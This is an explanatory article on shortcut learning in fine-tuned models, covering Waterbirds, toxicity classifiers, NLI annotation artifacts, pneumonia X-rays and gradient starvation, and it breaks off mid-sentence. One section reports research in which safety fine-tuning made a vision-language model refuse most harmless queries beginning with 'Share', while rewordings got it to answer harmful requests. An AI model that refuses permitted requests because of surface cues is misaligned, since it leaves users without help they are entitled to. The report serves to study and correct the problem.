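# Shortcut learning in fine-tuned models and the loss of out-of-distribution performance

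## What a shortcut is and how its cost is measured

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data resembling the training data but fails on other data where the intended rule would still work. A common example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass under them. It does well on most photographs of cows but badly on a cow on a beach. Similarly, a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did poorly on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Researchers had long studied such failures under separate names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) treated them as one problem.

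Many models are trained in two stages. A developer first trains a network on a broad dataset, such as a large collection of text or the labelled photographs of ImageNet, to produce a pretrained model. Someone then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. "Full" fine-tuning updates every weight in the network. The network can be divided into two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns an input into a list of numbers called features. The head, which is the last layer, combines those features into an answer. To adapt an ImageNet model to distinguish between two kinds of bird, a developer replaces the head with a new one that has two outputs and continues training.

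The ordinary way to train is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Each answer gets a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's answer and $\ell$ the loss. The formula contains no term for how the model produced that answer.

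### Loss on two distributions

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. Write $P_{\text{ID}}$ and $P_{\text{OOD}}$ for the two probability distributions over inputs and labels. A model then has two expected losses:

$$L_{\text{ID}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{ID}}}[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)], \qquad L_{\text{OOD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{OOD}}}[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)]$$

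A test set split off at random from the fine-tuning data estimates only $L_{\text{ID}}$. Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, define a shortcut by comparing its ID and OOD losses with those of the intended solution $\theta^*$, which they take to be the one with the lowest loss over both distributions together. A shortcut solution $\theta_s$ has nearly the same ID loss, $L_{\text{ID}}(\theta_s) \approx L_{\text{ID}}(\theta^*)$, but a far higher OOD loss, $L_{\text{OOD}}(\theta_s) \gg L_{\text{OOD}}(\theta^*)$.

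Wen and colleagues also tried a simple case, training small networks on labels that followed the curve $1.5x^5 + 2x$, plus a little noise, for $x$ between 0 and 1. The curve $1.5x^4 + 2x$ is almost the same on that interval. They gave each network an extra input that nudged it towards one curve or the other. Between 0 and 1, all the networks had an error of about 0.10 against the true curve, roughly the size of the noise, so testing there could hardly have distinguished them. Between 1 and 2, the network nudged towards $x^5$ had an error of 0.24, and the one nudged towards $x^4$ had an error of 9.06.

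### A taxonomy of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets and illustrate them with a toy task of distinguishing stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

The outermost set holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer 'star' if the picture has a white pixel", which gives the same answer for both shapes. The next set holds the rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these overfit, meaning they are right on the training pictures but wrong on new pictures from the same source. The third set holds the rules that also pass an ID test. The toy task has at least three of these: a model can go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. The innermost set holds the intended rule,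 here shape, which also passes OOD tests. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the ID test but fail the OOD test.

The network in this experiment, which had three fully connected layers, learned to classify objects by location. Its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons appeared in each other's places. A convolutional network's design prevents it from learning this shortcut, so the same data can lead to a shortcut in one architecture but not in another. Whether a test reveals the shortcut depends on what the test changes. Randomising object size would reveal that a network counts white pixels, but it would not affect a network that relies on location, as long as the positions kept their old pattern.

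This behavioural definition is the most common, but there are others. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no agreed formal definition in the field. Besides definitions based on OOD failure, they list work that counts any non-causal correlate of the label as a shortcut, and work that counts any feature that tiny adversarial changes can flip. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a statistical definition, which splits the input into a core feature and a spurious one. The spurious feature must add information about the label, beyond what the core feature gives, in training but not in deployment. Strictly interpreted, this excludes every task in which the core feature completely determines the label, such as the cow on the grass, because the spurious feature cannot add any information.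 The behavioural definition includes these tasks, but applying it requires an OOD test.

The core feature is the property that should decide the answer, and the shortcut feature is a property that only occurred alongside it in the training data. The link between the shortcut feature and the label is called a spurious correlation. It is a property of the dataset, and a model trained on that data may or may not learn to rely on it.

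### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Much of the research on spurious correlations uses Waterbirds, a small image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs, labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and the rest "landbird", and pasted each bird onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the test set, they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds.

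A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut feature. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on inferring groups without group labels, lists the size of each of the four.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Rule "water means waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
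| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |

(Readers who go to the literature may find the labels swapped. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, print the same four training counts in an order that would make landbirds on water the smallest group. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the smallest is waterbirds on land.)

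A rule that ignores the bird and uses only the background is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. The 240 images it gets wrong make up the minority groups, where the correlation between bird and background does not hold. On the test set, the rule is right on 2,255 + 642 = 2,897 of 5,794 images, exactly half.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of a model's group accuracies, and for this rule it is zero. A model's accuracy on any new mixture of the same four groups is a weighted average of its four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy. This lower bound does not apply to images outside the four groups, such as a bird photographed over a car park.

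Sagawa and colleagues report an "average accuracy" that weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, because the test set is balanced and the training set is not. This average therefore estimates ID accuracy, and the background rule would score 95% on it. The minority groups carry only 5% of the weight, so even total failure on them lowers the average by no more than five points.

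Real networks fall somewhere between the background rule and the intended one. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, with ERM until it classified every training image correctly, the minority ones included. On the test set it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped after a single pass through the data, the average was 93.8% and the worst group 6.7%. The ERM run in *ExMap*, with the same architecture and other settings, reached 98.1% and 76.8%. Across these three runs the average moves by about four points and the worst group by seventy, so a worst-group figure for "ERM on Waterbirds" means little without the training settings. (The same paper of Sagawa and colleagues also trains against the worst group directly, with a method named Group DRO.)

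Another reason to balance the test set is to reduce sampling noise. With 642 images in a group, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about two points. If the test set were as skewed as the training set, only about 64 of its waterbirds would be on land, and the standard error would be about six points.

### Three measures of the cost

The "cost of the shortcut" can refer to more than one quantity. The ID–OOD gap is accuracy on an in-distribution (ID) test minus accuracy on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. For the background rule on Waterbirds, with the balanced test set as the OOD test, this gap is 95 − 50 = 45 points. The majority–minority gap is accuracy on the groups where the correlation holds minus accuracy on the groups where it doesn't. For the same rule, this gap is 100 points.

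On Waterbirds, the ID–OOD gap is proportional to the gap between majority and minority accuracy. If a model scores $M$ on majority images and $m$ on minority images, its ID accuracy is $0.95M + 0.05m$ and its accuracy on a balanced test set is $0.5M + 0.5m$, so the ID–OOD gap is $0.45(M - m)$. The same model would have a different ID–OOD gap on a test set with a different mixture, so these gaps are hard to compare between datasets. Neither gap is enough to identify the cause. A model may do worse on waterbirds on land because the forest misleads it, or because it had few waterbirds to learn from.

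To find out how much of an accuracy loss a shortcut causes, one has to change the shortcut feature alone and measure how much accuracy is recovered. Kirichenko and colleagues did this by replacing every test background with uniform grey. Their ERM model had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A model that they trained and tested only on grey backgrounds, and which therefore had no background to exploit, reached 95.5%. Removing the backgrounds thus recovered about 20 of the 26.2 points that the first model lost on its worst group, and 4.5 of those points seem to reflect the difficulty of telling the birds apart. The split is approximate because the four groups collapse into two without backgrounds.

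*ExMap* reports a very different result from what seems to be the same experiment: removing the backgrounds cut the ERM model's average accuracy from 98.1% to 44.2%. The most likely explanation is that images with blanked-out backgrounds are unlike anything in the training data, so the model's predictions depend on incidental details of the editing and the training run. If so, part of the drop is due to how unfamiliar the images are, and an intervention needs a control for that effect.

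*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) controlled for the effects of image editing when measuring how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. The study took images from nine broad ImageNet classes, cut out the foreground objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images. The new background came from an image of the same class in one set, Mixed-Same, and from an image of a random class in the other, Mixed-Rand. Both sets have the same editing damage, but the background stops matching the object only in Mixed-Rand, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the background's influence. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. The mismatched background therefore accounts for 6 points of the roughly 20-point drop from the originals to Mixed-Rand, and comparing only those two sets would overstate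 its influence.

Another method is to change the training data instead of the test image. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) measures how much accuracy a network loses on clean test data when it is trained on skewed rather than clean data. Kirichenko and colleagues provide numbers for such a comparison on Waterbirds. Their model trained with balanced backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, against 73.8% for the model trained on the usual skewed set. This 18-point difference is close to the 20-point difference from greying out the background. However, balancing also adds examples of the rare combinations of bird and background, so this comparison changes two things at once.

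Li and colleagues propose a measure based on two types of image pairs: the same kind of bird on different backgrounds, and different kinds of bird on the same background. For each type, they compute how often the model gives both images the same answer, minus how often the images truly share a label. A rule that uses only the background scores −1 on the first type and +1 on the second. Subtracting the first score from the second and halving the result gives the shortcut bias, which is 1 for this rule and 0 for a model that goes by the bird. The measure applies only to a named pair of features. This restriction matters because Li and colleagues also prove that whenever a core feature exists and the model makes some errors, some shortcut feature exists relative to it. By that standard, nearly every imperfect model has a shortcut, so saying only that one exists explains very little.

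When a dataset has two shortcuts, the accuracy lost when both fail can also be much larger than the sum of the losses when each fails alone. In UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars, both the background and an object beside the car correlate with the car's class. *ExMap* reports that an ERM model's accuracy was 8.2 points below average when only the background was unusual for the class, 14.2 points below when only the object was, and 69.0 points below when both were. When one cue still matched the class, it compensated for much of the effect of the other, so a test that changes only one feature can badly understate how much the model depends on the two together.

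### Other causes of OOD loss

A model can lose accuracy on new data without relying on a shortcut. For example, the new images may be blurrier, show species that were absent from training, or have labels from annotators who followed different conventions. Fine-tuning can also distort useful features the pretrained model already had. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) attributes shares of a performance change to individual shifts in the data. It also notes that many shifts have no effect on a given model and that some improve its performance.

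Some general methods divide such a drop in performance by cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) considers a model that predicts employment, trained in one American state and used in another. Performance may drop because the mix of people differs (a shift in the inputs $X$) or because similar people have different outcomes (a shift in $Y$ given $X$). The method compares the model's expected loss in the two states over a shared distribution of inputs. Any difference there must come from the shift in $Y$ given $X$, and the method attributes the rest of the drop to the shift in $X$.

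This is useful, but it does not distinguish shortcuts from other causes of the loss. On Waterbirds, the bird in the picture determines the label in both training and test, so $Y$ given $X$ never changes and the whole loss is attributed to a shift in the inputs, as it would be if the test photographs were merely blurred. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives a more relevant distinction, taken from the OOD-Bench benchmark. Roughly, correlation shift means that familiar features have a new relation to the label, and diversity shift means that the features themselves are new. Shortcuts reduce performance under correlation shift. Even then, attributing a loss to a particular shortcut requires intervening on that feature.

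### Who decides what is intended

Every definition above depends on an intended rule, which the training data cannot specify. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and that a network cannot possibly infer from the star-and-moon pictures whether it should classify by shape or by location. People find shape obvious because they already expect it to matter.

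An image's background can help a model classify the object in it. Xiao and colleagues trained models on backgrounds alone, and these still classified 40 to 50% of test images correctly, where guessing would give 11%. When they trained a model on randomised backgrounds, its accuracy fell much less when backgrounds changed, but it was less accurate on the original photographs. If future images will come from the same source as the training images, the background is evidence, and ignoring it lowers accuracy. The background becomes a shortcut when someone wants the model to work on images with different scenery.

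Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the Waterbirds task, making the background the thing to predict and the bird the distraction. The two tasks have identical labels on the 4,555 majority images and differ only on the 240 minority images. Without those 240, nothing in the dataset would indicate which task the model's designers meant.

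## How shortcuts enter fine-tuning data, and the losses they cause

The correlation between bird and background in Waterbirds is deliberate. In most fine-tuning datasets, such correlations are unintended and arise from ordinary data collection and labelling. Two things may often occur together in the world, the people who write or label the examples may have habits, the selection of examples may be skewed, or the place or instrument that produced them may have left traces in the data. These sources overlap, and one dataset can have several of them.

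### Things that occur together

People who write abusive comments online often name the group they are attacking. In a collection of real comments, those that mention certain groups can therefore be toxic more often than the rest, and a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification* (2019) reports that an early model from Conversation AI, a research initiative of Jigsaw and Google, wrongly associated the names of frequently attacked groups with toxicity.

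The usual test data for this problem come from Civil Comments, a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017 and released its archive. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) published a large set of online comments in which crowd workers had marked references to identities. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, turned such data into a classification task named CivilComments. Each comment is labeled toxic or not toxic and marked for which of eight identities it mentions (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White). Pairing each identity with each label gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Training and test comments come from different articles.

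In *WILDS*, a model trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but its accuracy was 57.4% on toxic comments that mention other religions. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) also found that ERM had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy of the methods it compared. The paper treats good worst-group accuracy as a sign that a model does not use identity as an indicator of toxicity.

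The errors behind the 57.4% worst-group accuracy in *WILDS* are toxic comments that the model failed to flag. A model that treated the mention of a religion as a sign of toxicity would instead flag harmless comments, so that shortcut does not readily explain the result. Part of the explanation is that toxic comments are rare. They make up 7.99% of the full archive, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), so a model can achieve good average accuracy by labeling uncertain cases "not toxic". Reweighting the two labels during training raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%, which suggests that much of the loss came from this imbalance.

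*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a result that fits the shortcut better. A CivilComments model had its lowest accuracy, 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, so it flagged more than half of them as toxic. The model may have relied on the identity term, but comments about race may also be harder to judge. Separating these explanations would require changing only the identity term in each comment.

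Names and places also go together. A person whose surname ends in "-kov" is more likely than most to have been born in Russia, and a language model can use this link to answer questions about someone it has no information on. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, built a controlled version of the problem. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth city, university and employer, and tied surnames to attributes with a strength $\rho$ between 0 and 1. With probability $\rho$, a person got the attribute value assigned to their surname. Otherwise the value came at random from all $k$ possible values. Someone who guesses from the surname is then right with probability

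$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

Wang and colleagues trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on texts about roughly half of a set of people, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about 5,000 people from that half. For refusal fine-tuning, they added questions about people the models had never seen, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. The intended rule is to answer questions about familiar people and decline for everyone else. They then tested each model on 5,000 other familiar people and 5,000 unfamiliar ones. Both groups' names came from the same distribution, so a name alone did not indicate who was unfamiliar.

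As $\rho$ rose, the models declined fewer of the questions they should have declined and recalled fewer facts about the familiar people. The larger models degraded too. An accuracy score could easily fail to reflect the missing refusals, because a guess from the surname is often right when $\rho$ is high. The refusal examples contain no attributes, so the link between surname and attribute must come from the other training data. Cleaning up the refusal examples would probably not remove it.

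Wang and colleagues looked for a similar effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, without fine-tuning them. They asked factual questions and measured how often the names in the question and the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names appeared together more often, the models gave more confident and more consistent answers, and standard methods for spotting wrong answers worked less well in the two smaller models. This is weaker evidence than the invented biographies, because the researchers did not vary how often the names appeared together, which may correlate with other things, such as how famous the subject is. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for models released in 2026.

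### What annotators do

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Researchers built SNLI and MultiNLI, two of the main datasets, by showing crowd workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

In natural language inference, a model judges how a hypothesis relates to a premise, so the task should be impossible without the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on test sentences from the training genres and 52.3% on sentences from other genres,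 compared with about 35% for the most common label.

This is probably because the workers wanted to write quickly. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate something, so words like "nobody" and "never" signal contradiction. So does "sleeping", which contradicts any activity, and "cat", apparently because many of the photographs behind SNLI showed dogs. For a neutral hypothesis, workers often added a reason or purpose the premise did not mention. For an entailed one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". SNLI's instructions may have encouraged both habits, since their example had two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis and puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral one. The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words or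 punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

Replacing human annotators with a language model does not get rid of the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on datasets written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on another model's sentences than on SNLI, so text from different models may share some patterns that the crowd workers' sentences lack.

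A model that sees the premise as well as the hypothesis might not rely on these cues. To check, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("Easy") and wrong ("Hard"). The best of the three full models they tested scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. On MultiNLI's training genres, the figures were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. The Hard examples come from the same source as the rest, so they are more like the minority groups of Waterbirds than like data from elsewhere. Some may be hard for other reasons, such as odd wording or a doubtful label, so cues in the hypothesis may not explain the whole 21-point gap on SNLI.

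Another quick way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models learn to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words in the hypothesis. They built a test set, HANS, from 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The overlap rule gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest, as with the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor".

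They tested three versions of the rule on BERT, a pretrained language model that they had fine-tuned on MultiNLI. In the table, each row's training counts include those in the row below.

| The rule answers "entailment" when the hypothesis is | MultiNLI training examples where the rule is right | Where it is wrong | BERT on HANS where the rule is right | Where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| built from words of the premise | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
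| an unbroken stretch of the premise | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

BERT's accuracy was 84% on MultiNLI's own test set but about 55% on HANS as a whole, where guessing gives 50%. BERT got every HANS example wrong in which the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, such as the premise "The judge called the lawyer" with the hypothesis "The lawyer called the judge".

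HANS is somewhat harder for people too, but crowd workers, unlike the models, had nearly the same accuracy on entailed and non-entailed examples. They scored 76% overall, and three linguists averaged 97%. BERT also seems to have had the syntactic information it needed, since the same pretrained model had done well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute most of the failure to the training data. Architecture also matters, because a model that used parse trees did better than the others on some of the examples.

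### Which examples someone selects

Selecting examples can create a correlation even when every label is right. Gururangan and colleagues point out that this can happen when people try to repair SNLI by discarding training examples that are easy to guess. If they remove every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels.

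Safety data have a similar weakness. Developers often teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on a curated set in which harmful requests have refusals as their answers and harmless ones have ordinary answers. If the curators phrase the two halves differently, the phrasing predicts the refusal. (Curated answers can also carry broader traits, such as a persona.)

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found a shortcut in VLGuard, a safety dataset for vision-language models, which take an image and text together. More than 80% of the harmless queries in VLGuard begin with "what", while "share" begins only harmful ones. After fine-tuning on VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, refused 4.48% of the harmless test queries as written and 91.76% of the same queries reworded to begin with "Share".

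The original model, before safety fine-tuning, refused 0.36% of the queries in both versions, so the fine-tuning must have created the effect. Masking the word "Share" also lowered the probability of a refusal. A larger model with 13 billion parameters did no better, and its refusal rate rose from 4.84% to 92.63% with the new wording. The shortcut also weakens safety, because other changes of wording led the fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests they had previously refused.

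Chen and colleagues also tested harmless queries from another dataset, SPA-VL, without rewording them. The original 7B model refused 14.72% of these, and the fine-tuned model refused 68.68%. Opening words probably do not explain the increase, since SPA-VL's queries also mostly begin with "what", which VLGuard links to ordinary answers. The model may have learned other surface cues, or it may have become more likely to refuse anything unfamiliar.

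As a remedy, they tried training without refusals as target answers. Their most successful version pushed the model's internal features for harmful requests towards a random vector. The resulting model refused only 7.56% of the harmless queries that began with "Share", but it had nearly stopped refusing altogether and answered 94% of harmful requests with irrelevant text. The refusal rate does not count irrelevant replies to harmless queries, so the opening word may still affect the model's answers to them.

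### Where the data come from

The pneumonia network that recognised hospitals used the source of the scans as its shortcut feature. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They then tested it on new scans from both institutions and on scans from a third source, Indiana University.

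The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana scans. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of scans had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% in the NIH data. Many of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled the hospital's scans counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Because of this difference in pneumonia rates, ranking scans by hospital alone predicts the label with an AUC of 0.861. A network can easily follow this rule, since one that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the scans from these two. The metal token that technicians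 place beside the patient was a strong clue, but covering it would not have hidden the hospital, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH scan were each sufficient to identify it with at least 95% confidence.

Most of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 seems to come from losing an advantage that existed only on the mixed test set. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone. Knowing the hospital does not help to rank patients within a single hospital, so these lower scores better measure how well the network reads a scan. The Indiana score of 0.815 is no worse than either.

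To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals causes harm, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | At NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
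| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well at Indiana as at the training hospitals. With unequal rates, it did better on the ID test and worse at Indiana. Someone choosing between these five networks by their ID scores would therefore pick the one with the lowest OOD score. The widening gap between ID and OOD scores is much clearer than the size of the drop at Indiana, which is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

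Shortcuts can arise even in data from a single hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell scans of ward patients from those of emergency patients without error, and the two groups had pneumonia rates of 41.1% and 32.8%, respectively. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency scans with inverted colours. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

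Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube. It might then do well at every hospital that uses this treatment and still miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis most.

### Why more data from the same source does not help

The expected ID loss is an average of the losses on the groups $g$, weighted by the share $p_g$ of each group in the source:

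$$L_{\text{ID}}(\theta) = \sum_g p_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

More examples from the same source make the training loss a more precise estimate of this sum, but they don't change the shares $p_g$. A larger test set from that source has the same shares, so it also estimates this sum more precisely but still doesn't measure out-of-distribution performance.

How much this matters depends on how often the source produces counterexamples. In VLGuard, no harmless query begins with "share". If the curators kept collecting queries in the same way and this pattern held, no amount of extra data would remove the correlation between the word and harmful queries.

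X-rays are different because the scan often leaves the diagnosis in doubt, and the hospital then adds real information. Suppose a shadow on a scan is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. By Bayes' rule, seeing the shadow multiplies the odds of pneumonia by ten. At Mount Sinai's rate of 34.2%, the odds rise from 0.52 to 5.2, a probability of 84%. At NIH's rate of 1.2%, they rise from 0.012 to 0.12, a probability of 11%. The best possible predictor for the mixture of both hospitals therefore assigns the same shadow a different probability at each hospital. More data from the two hospitals brings a network closer to that predictor, and so closer to relying on the hospital.

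Wang and colleagues prove a related result for kernel regression, a method that predicts a label from similar training examples and that approximates very wide neural networks. In their model, labels are +1 or −1. In one part of the input space a correlation predicts the label with 99% accuracy, and in the rest both labels are equally likely. The average label has absolute value 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the correlated part and 0 elsewhere. They show that, under some technical assumptions, a predictor that fits all $N$ training examples exactly still approaches these averages on new inputs as $N$ grows. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected distance from them is at most of order $\delta^{-1}N^{-\alpha}$ for some positive $\alpha$.

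So with more data, the predictor becomes more certain about inputs it has never seen, provided they lie in the correlated part. A filter that identifies guesses by their low confidence will miss these guesses. The theorem is about telling a guess from a remembered fact. It does not predict a high error rate as long as the correlation holds, because the guesses in this model are right 99% of the time.

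In natural language inference, the premise and hypothesis usually determine the answer, and some examples contradict the overlap rule, so more data might help somewhat. But these counterexamples are very rare, with only 261 among MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples, or about one in 1,500. A test set of 10,000 drawn in the same way would contain about seven. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation and the hypothesis has none, so a model can get those right with a second shortcut (answer "contradiction" when the negation disappears) and still rely on the overlap rule elsewhere. McCoy and colleagues think any dataset crowdsourced this way would have the same shortage, since MultiNLI already covers several genres.

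Adding different data helped much more. With 30,000 added examples built from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of the original training set, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. Some of this improvement came from learning the templates. In a further experiment, some templates were left out of the added data and used for testing, and the results were mixed. On one omitted template, BERT's score fell from 100% before the data was added to 0% afterward. In that template, a passive premise such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails its hypothesis, "The tourists supported the authors". The added data still contained many passive premises labeled "non-entailment", so BERT had probably learned to treat the passive itself as a sign of that label.

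## Why training picks the shortcut

A model can usually fit a skewed dataset with either the intended rule or the shortcut, and the intended rule often fits better, as on Waterbirds. Training still tends to move towards the shortcut first. This happens even in a classifier with only two weights, which is small enough to work through by hand.

### A two-feature example

Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The core feature $x_c$ always equals $0.2y$, so its sign gives the label every time, but its values are small. The shortcut feature $x_s$ equals $y$ in 95% of the examples and $-y$ in the other 5%, which are the minority examples. A logistic classifier computes $w_c x_c + w_s x_s$ and answers with the sign of the result. Multiplying that result by $y$ gives a score $m$, which is positive when the answer is right:

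$$m = \begin{cases} 0.2\,w_c + w_s & \text{on the 95\%} \\ 0.2\,w_c - w_s & \text{on the 5\%} \end{cases}$$

The loss on an example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. With a learning rate of 1, each step of gradient descent adds to the weights the average, over all examples, of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\; y\,(x_c, x_s)$$

The fraction is 0.5 when $m$ is zero, and it shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes right and confident.

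Both weights start at zero, so the first step adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the core weight and 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45 to the shortcut weight. The classifier is now right on the 95% and wrong on the 5%, as if it used the shortcut alone. The table shows what happens as training continues (values after the first row are approximate).

| Steps | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Score on the 95% | Score on the 5% |
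|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.47 | −0.43 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 | −2.4 |
| 600 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 49 | 1.5 | 11.2 | 8.3 |

The shortcut weight peaks after about 60 steps, and the minority examples come right only after about 600. Each of these steps uses the whole dataset, so someone who stopped after a few passes would have a shortcut classifier. The Waterbirds runs described earlier have the same pattern, with a far lower worst-group accuracy after one pass than at the end of training. (A pass there contains many gradient steps, so the step counts are not comparable.)

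### Gradient starvation

The core weight grows by 0.1 at the first step but by only 0.018 at step 60, because by then the shortcut already gives the right answer on 95% of the examples, and those examples contribute very little gradient. Half of the remaining growth comes from the other 5%.

The effect is easier to see without the minority examples. If the classifier had only the core feature, its core weight would reach about 5.1 after 70 steps. With the shortcut feature present as well, the core weight is about 0.8 at that point. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this kind of slowdown, and Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and $z_j^*$ the trained model's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature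 $j$ if

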